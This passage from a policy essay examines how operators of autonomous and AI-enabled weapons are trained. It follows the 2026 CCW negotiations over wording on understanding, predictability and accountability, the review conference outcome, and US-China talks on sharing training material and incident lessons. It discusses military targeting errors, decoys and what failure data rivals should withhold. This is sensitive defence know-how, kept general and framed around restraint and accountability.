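The draft encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, but only on legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful. It does not encourage instructors to compare their courses directly. States may withhold information about their reviews for reasons of national security or commercial secrecy. These exchanges could still help instructors if a state approved a weapon only for operators with certain training and shared that condition.

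### What training can change when the weapon chooses

Unlike someone who reviews Maven's recommendations and can reject a bad one, the operator of an autonomous weapon may have no recommendation to review. Training therefore matters mostly before launch, when people decide where, when and against what to use the weapon.

Suppose testers find that a drone designed to attack armoured vehicles mistakes one tractor in 50 for a target. If it passes 100 tractors on a harvest afternoon, it will attack two on average. A commander who knows about the fault might wait until night, when only five tractors are out, which would reduce the average to 0.1 even though the drone is no more accurate. The enemy column might leave before then, but the commander could weigh that risk against the danger to farmers. A good test for this commander would include several missions on which the right answer is not to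 launch.

If testers could not tell when the drone made mistakes, or how often, the instructor would have little to teach. Box III would then rule out the drone, because it prohibits using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Training is useful only for weapons predictable enough for someone to learn their limits, so the training clauses depend on the draft's predictability requirements, which were much more controversial.

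### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The fullest public record of the debate is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of speech-recognition transcripts with no official status. The software often writes "laws" or "loss" for LAWS, so small differences in quoted wording may be transcription errors.

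According to the United Nations transcript, Britain proposed on 2 September training everyone in the chain of command and control, "in particular" those operating the weapon. Ukraine said that guidance and training make people more competent to use LAWS. Britain also saw special value in the voluntary exchange on legal reviews, because it could build international confidence in the standards states apply.

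The next morning, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft with what he called a small amendment to the paragraph containing the first training clause. He explained that understanding is "difficult to ensure", so states would instead ensure that a weapon "can be understood".

The new wording still recommends training personnel, but toward a weaker goal. Under the December wording, a state would fall short if its operators did not understand the weapon, which a test could reveal. A state might meet the new wording with an intelligible weapon and a good manual, even if nobody had read the manual. Centcom's reported misunderstanding of Maven illustrates the difference, since staff could presumably have learned the system's limits but some never did.

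In den Bosch had a point, since no government can guarantee what every soldier understands. The new wording also gives designers a useful incentive to make weapons understandable, because no amount of training would allow a weapon that nobody could understand to meet the requirement. But the same revision weakened that incentive by removing "explainable" from the qualities a system should have. A better compromise might have been to ensure that personnel "have demonstrated" their understanding, which a state can check.

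The softer wording appears to have survived. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, when in den Bosch presented the adopted report to the committee preparing the CCW's review conference, he said its safeguards rested on a requirement that the use and effects of LAWS "can be understood".

### The disputes of the last two days

On the afternoon of 3 September, delegates went through most of the revised draft paragraph by paragraph. The United Nations transcript records no objection to training itself, but several disputes affected what a training clause would achieve:

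| Subject | December 2025 draft | Revised draft of 3 September 2026 | Changes that states sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the weapon | Effects "are understood" | Effects "can be understood" | United States: link this to compliance with IHL |
| Training for accountability | "Should" | "Should" | Russia and India: "are encouraged to" |
| Review after major modifications | "Should" | "Must", in line with existing obligations | United States and Russia: remove this provision |
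| Handling of incidents | "Must" have internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act | "Must" have internal mechanisms, with less detail | Russia: "are encouraged to"; United States: "need to" |

The American proposal to link understanding to IHL, which Pakistan and Ireland were willing to consider, could narrow what instructors have to teach. IHL mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer fighting, so a course designed only to ensure compliance might neglect the danger of shooting down an allied jet, a lesson the Patriot crews needed. Switzerland was open to a closer link but pointed out that measures framed as "should" can serve purposes beyond legal compliance. The clause in Box V would cover friendly fire better because it is meant to reduce unintended engagements of any kind.

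Russia wanted to replace "should" in that second clause with a weaker verb because the clause concerns measures that states take at national level. Switzerland asked whether this would further weaken "very practical measures". Ireland said that "should" was already quite a weak word, and Sweden also preferred to keep it. Neither wording creates a legal duty, but "should" lets others say that a state without a training course has fallen short. If states are only encouraged to train their personnel, a state without a course has merely declined a suggestion, as it could under the REAIM Pathways.

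The recommendation to train probably did not become a "must". Shortly before adoption, Turkey listed paragraphs containing that word, according to a later United Nations transcript. The list included the paragraph on legal reviews. If the numbering had simply moved up by one, it included neither of the paragraphs on training, but Turkey did not present the list as complete. Turkey also said that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

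The disputes over modifications and incidents also affect training. A review of an updated weapon could reveal a new fault that operators need to learn about, and an incident investigation could provide a case for the next exercise. If states weaken both the reviews and the investigations, instructors will have less to teach, even if states keep their promise to train people.

States disagreed even more over the predictability requirement. The United States preferred to delete the subparagraph on reliability, predictability and traceability, though it was willing to work on the concepts, and Israel supported deletion. Turkey objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it was not asking for absolute predictability, but that people cannot anticipate a weapon's effects unless its behaviour is predictable. For training, Pakistan's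 argument seems right, because an instructor can teach from a known error rate or a list of conditions in which the system performs badly, even if neither is perfect.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, even before the text became public, campaigners had criticised leading countries for stalling.

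### Whether training displaces prohibitions

Many delegations want a "two-tier approach" that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Training falls under the regulations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) praised this structure as a valuable framework. The risk is that governments will adopt the regulations they find easy and drop the prohibitions.

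Supporters of a ban do not oppose training. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the paragraph that contains the accountability clause, but insists that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants more than training. Its August working paper, ICRC (2026), defends the draft's prohibitions and its requirements for human judgement and control. A summary of the paper, ICRC (2026), adds that a future treaty should ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

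A weapon that targets people shows why training cannot replace such a ban. A commander may know that a drone cannot recognise a surrendering soldier, but that knowledge does not help if the soldier surrenders after launch and nobody is watching. The commander could decide never to use the drone near people, but an army that expected every commander to do so would have little reason to buy it.

The worry is also political, because a government that opposes new restrictions can point to its training courses as proof that it acts responsibly. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. A training clause without a standard is consistent with that position, because each state would design its own course.

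The events of 3 September give the worry some support. In den Bosch's revision kept the recommendations on training but deleted a paragraph under which states would not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. The December version of that paragraph had allowed states to keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The revision also added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgement. Sri Lanka objected that the added words could turn a legal duty into an operational preference, and Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the measures for human control as an "optional menu".

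But this does not show that training displaced the prohibitions. In den Bosch said he had removed the paragraph because some states rejected "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing duties. No delegation in the formal debate offered more training in exchange for the deletion, though the informal talks have no public transcript. The main bans on use also remained in the revised draft, despite Russian and American requests to reword them. In den Bosch would probably have removed the paragraph on manufacture even if the text had never mentioned training. States agree more easily on provisions that require little of them, such as an undefined promise to train people.

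### Training as common ground

States can act on training now while they still argue about bans, and this is the best reply to the worry. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the group that adopted the report, and none of them needs a treaty to teach its commanders when not to launch a weapon.

Some teaching material already exists. UNIDIR scheduled four workshops alongside the final session, based on realistic uses of LAWS on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for delegates. In March it had also previewed a field manual with similar scenarios. Military instructors could use such scenarios without revealing anything about their own weapons, then add a secret version that covers the faults of a particular system.

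The agreement may be shallow, though, because each state can support "appropriate" training and decide for itself what is appropriate. A better sign of common ground would be agreement on one modest requirement, such as testing personnel on the current version of a weapon before they may authorise its use.

Such a requirement would also make training less useful as a substitute for prohibitions. If most commanders failed a fair test because nobody could teach them how a weapon behaved, the results would be evidence for banning or restricting it. Governments would be reluctant to publish those results, but their own lawyers could use them in a legal review.

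### The outcome in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the group's work. Opposition to binding rules was well known. In March, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint named Russia and the United States among the states that considered existing law sufficient. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 CCW parties. Those 66 are just over half of the CCW's 128 parties, enough to win an ordinary vote but not to secure a decision by consensus.

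Austria had told the preparatory committee that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the remaining issues. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted the conference to authorise negotiations on a protocol, a separate treaty under the CCW. Brazil, Mexico, Ireland and others also pressed for binding rules.

They did not get that mandate because opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked treaty negotiations on 21 November, Jurist reported. The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument, and left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding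 rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

Legal form matters less for training than for the prohibitions. A binding protocol could contain a training clause so vague that any army would satisfy it, while a non-binding framework could include a test and a schedule for refreshers. Binding force would help most if the clause were precise enough to establish that a state had broken it. The CCW's protocol on mines is a precedent for a binding training clause.

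The group could improve the clauses in 2027 without first settling the larger dispute. It could require personnel to show that they understand a weapon before they use it, and again after any change that affects how the weapon chooses targets. It could also extend the voluntary exchange from legal reviews to training, because Britain's argument that exchange builds confidence in other states' standards applies equally well to training courses.

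## Exchange between rivals: the United States and China

Rival states have the most need for confidence in each other's training standards, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep their training secret. American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI unofficially since 2019, and their governments have held official talks on AI since 2024. Very little of what either group has published is about training operators.

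### The unofficial talks

Diplomats call official negotiations "Track 1" and meetings of private experts, many of them former officials, "Track 2". In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private foundations paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries and continued through the pandemic.

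The two teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also started a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions their governments had published but did not try to write shared ones. Instructors from the two countries would need similar groundwork before they could compare courses.

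Another group met in Thailand in May 2024, at the same time as the first official American-Chinese talks on AI in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the group's work through interviews with retired general Jack Shanahan and an unnamed former senior American official. The group had begun with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said the two sides talked past each other until they wrote down their definitions.

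The group then turned to testing, partly because of a role-playing exercise in which one country's weapon kills a pilot from the other. The attacker's government tries to prove that an algorithm was at fault, but the participants realised that nobody would believe this explanation in a tense relationship. After the Tornado shootdown, Britain could rely on evidence from an ally, but rivals would probably assume that the attack was deliberate. Because neither government would let the other lead an inquiry into its forces, the group worked on standards for investigating accidents.

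The discussions were sometimes uncomfortable. The former official recalled a Chinese participant who proposed a "75% safety level" and asked whether that would mean one dead American. The official thought this might have been a joke.

### What the joint Brookings article proposes

Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue set out their own views in the Sisson collection. In the opening model, Sisson traces a military crisis to a technical failure or to a government's use of an AI system, including "accidental" destruction. The order that led a Patriot battery to shoot down the F/A-18 would fit that label. But the model does not distinguish between an operator who misunderstood the system and one who was careless, which an instructor would need to know.

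Colin Kahl notes that outsiders can hardly tell a drone that contains AI from one that does not, and that a government that revealed enough to prove the difference might expose secrets. He therefore looks for steps that neither side would regret. The two countries could exchange testing principles and processes "(not code)", notify each other of peacetime exercises that involve AI, and report the safety lessons afterwards. A person would have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when fighters intercept a foreign aircraft.

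Xiao Qian describes the relationship as a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Xiao proposes that both governments identify the subjects that are too sensitive for cooperation and stop adding to them. They could then exchange safety principles and best practices and cooperate on capacity-building. The argument for starting there is that such contacts would make each side's actions easier to interpret and predict, and that the two governments need some trust before they can take up harder subjects.

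Sun Chenghao argues that a state claiming to have human control must be able to demonstrate it, because such control is often only "symbolic oversight". This is a problem for Kahl's rule on routine encounters, because an officer who presses "yes" within two seconds, knowing nothing about the system, has still authorised the shot.

None of the three discusses how operators should learn to use a system. Kahl's reports after exercises come closest, since they could include what the operators misunderstood. Sun also wants states to log cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what people expected. Instructors could use these logs, but Sun presents them as a way to find out why machines fail. The lack of attention to training is strange, because the main purpose of training is to prevent symbolic control.

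### What the governments have put in writing

China has accepted language on training in at least two international texts, the first REAIM Call to Action and the Geneva group's 2026 report. It did not join the Political Declaration or the two later REAIM texts. *PLA Daily* has advised commanders to practise overruling AI, which goes further than the training language China accepted in either text, but a newspaper article does not commit the government.

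Official contacts have dealt more with human control than with training. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same view months earlier, so unofficial talks may have contributed to the agreement. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the leaders' agenda in 2023 without such talks, though participants have an interest in believing that the talks matter.

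The nuclear understanding covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Software could still analyse radar and satellite data and produce a warning that missiles are on their way. Stanislav Petrov had to judge a warning of that kind in 1983. An officer in his position today would need to know how the software can go wrong, and a promise that a human will decide does not provide that knowledge.

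Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage mentions weapons, human control or training, and neither defines an "incident".

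According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum may be a better place to address training than the AI dialogue, which economic officials seem to run. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed AI that month during trade consultations.

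The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three descriptions of the commitment, which differ a good deal:

| Bessent's description | What it would require |
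|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | A person for every target that software such as Maven recommends |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" | A person for large strikes, but perhaps not for small ones |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human | A person who orders the campaign, even if software then chooses the targets |

Even the strictest version does not specify what the person must know. If people made the final decisions, as American commanders say, the strike on the school in Minab would have satisfied that version.

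China's written account is broader and vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence, but it contains no military commitment. No written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and officials could add a line on training to it.

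### Confidence-building measures

The incident channel and the planned military memorandum are confidence-building measures, which lower suspicion by correcting mistaken beliefs. A government that sees a rival's drones gathering near its coast may prepare for an attack. If the rival announced an exercise a month earlier and the drones stay in the announced area, the government has a reason to wait.

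*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a UNIDIR report by Puscas, traces how these measures developed during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which provided for notice of naval exercises. Thirty-five states agreed in 1975 to notify one another of major military activities and to allow observers, though both measures were voluntary. A 1986 agreement made such measures verifiable, and by 1990 they included on-site inspections.

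At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score possible measures for AI from 1 to 4 on "acceptability" (political feasibility) and "impact" (the benefit they expected). The table gives the average scores for ten of the measures.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practices in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
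| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hold military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Pay for or train experts who review the legality of weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
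| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates preferred talking and sharing to new institutions. They found national strategies the easiest to accept, probably because a strategy involves little political sacrifice. They expected the most benefit from joint principles on dangerous uses, which would commit them to more.

Operator training was not among the survey's options. The closest ones, best practice in testing and talks between armed forces, both scored well, so states would probably not reject an exchange on training outright. The survey supports little more than that. Puscas calls the results illustrative and does not give the number of states that took part. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 may mean nothing in a small group, and delegates who attend a workshop on confidence-building are likely to favour such measures. The scores are also anonymous, so they do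 not show what American or Chinese delegates would accept, if any attended.

### Helping an adversary

If American instructors taught Chinese officers to catch targeting errors, those officers would waste fewer missiles in a war against the United States, and no agreement could stop them from using their training that way.

But some of the errors that training prevents would hurt the country that shared the training. A Chinese air-defence crew might mistake an American patrol aircraft for an incoming missile, as the Patriot crew mistook the Tornado. The United States would be safer if that crew had practised with false alarms, and China has the same interest in how American crews are trained. The objection is much stronger against sharing ways to review targets faster, which would mainly help the other side fight.

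The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a similar problem. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and a collision could have started a fight that neither government wanted. Under the agreement's seventh article, each navy reported collisions and other incidents to the other's naval attaché, which it could do without improving the other's weapons. Puscas says the agreement and the hotline showed that such measures could build trust in a difficult strategic setting. The precedent supports Kahl's notifications and incident reports better than it supports an exchange of courses, because the two navies did not have to tell each other how they trained their crews.

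Rivals can also learn a good deal without any exchange, from public sources such as Hawley's account of Patriot training and the AutoPractices toolkit. An official exchange limited to general methods of that sort would give an adversary little new information. It would also be less useful, though instructors could still ask each other what had gone wrong when they tried the methods.

### Exposing weaknesses

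An enemy can learn about a system's faults from a syllabus, and just as much from high failure rates among operators. Kahl acknowledges that fears of espionage may keep both sides out of any arrangement, and those fears are reasonable. The former official told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting was probably assigned to collect intelligence on the Americans. The official didn't mind, because the Americans had come to pass on information anyway.

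That attitude works only if each delegation decides beforehand what it is willing to disclose. The risk depends mostly on the level of detail. An army that says it trains operators to deal with wrong labels, missed targets and outdated maps reveals almost nothing, because nearly every targeting system can fail in those ways. But if it says that version 4.2 of its vehicle-recognition aid mistakes snow-covered lorries for launchers, its rival learns how to make a decoy.

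Older cases are also safer to share. Britain published its main findings on the Tornado within about 14 months, including the overly broad missile criteria, although Patriot remained in service. By then an enemy could not count on the fault still being there. The United States and China could each hold back a case until they had fixed the fault or retired the system. The lessons would arrive late, but operators' habits of trust and inattention change more slowly than software, so an old case can still make a good exercise.

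### Checking what the other side does

The hardest objection to answer is that training is hard to verify. Satellites that can photograph a missile silo cannot show whether an officer understands a display, and neither country would let the other's inspectors into a targeting cell. A government could share an excellent syllabus that it had never taught to its own soldiers.

States have a poor record of self-reporting in a similar field. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, they are supposed to submit regular forms about their activities, but according to Puscas, few do so consistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger problem. Even honest governments sometimes submit wrong information because their agencies fail to coordinate, and a rival that notices the mistake may become more suspicious.

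Some exchanges do not need verification. If Chinese instructors give their American counterparts an exercise on false alarms, the Americans can try it and see if their own operators improve, whether or not the Chinese army uses it. Verification matters when one side wants reassurance about the other, for example that its crews near Taiwan know when to doubt what their screens show. Exchange can therefore improve each side's training, but it can offer only weak assurance about the other's.

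Each government could strengthen that assurance a little by inviting observers to watch its operators work through planted errors on an unclassified simulator. The host would choose which people and equipment the observers saw, but a host that had no such training would find the demonstration hard to stage. European states moved from voluntary notice in 1975 to on-site inspections by 1990, so checking can expand over time. However, those inspectors were checking troops and equipment, which are much easier to observe than competence.

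An exchange could also help after an accident. Suppose a Chinese drone shoots down an American aircraft and Beijing says the operator misread an alert. If China had shared its course outline and incident categories a year earlier, American officials could check whether the explanation was consistent with them. Consistency with these earlier documents would make the explanation somewhat more believable than if China produced supporting documents only afterward. It would not be proof, because a government could still disguise a deliberate attack as an operator's mistake. The investigation standards discussed in Thailand would also be needed.

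### What rivals could share

The three objections rule out some kinds of material and leave others largely untouched:

| Material | Share with a rival? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum outlines: topics, number of practice cases, refresher intervals | Yes | They reveal little about any one system |
| Incident categories, such as "wrong label" or "outdated data" | Yes | They help both sides explain an accident |
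| Methods for planting errors and scoring trainees | Yes | The receiver can test them on its own operators |
| Lessons from old accidents | Usually, after a delay | The fault may still exist in other systems |
| Operators' pass rates | Probably not | They show how ready a force is, and a rival cannot check them |
| Failure data from systems in service | No | An enemy could design decoys with them |
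| Tactics and wartime review times | No | They show how a force fights and how to overload it |

Operators would learn the most about a particular system from the material in the last two rows. Without it, each army can still learn how the other looks for faults in its software and how often its operators practise.

A first exchange could be very small. Each side would turn an accident it had already made public into a half-day lesson and teach it to the other's instructors. The United States could use the Patriot shootdowns. China would have to choose its own case, and a refusal would show early on that the exchange would not be mutual. If the lessons went well, the two armed forces could adopt Kahl's reports after exercises and include a paragraph on what operators had misunderstood.
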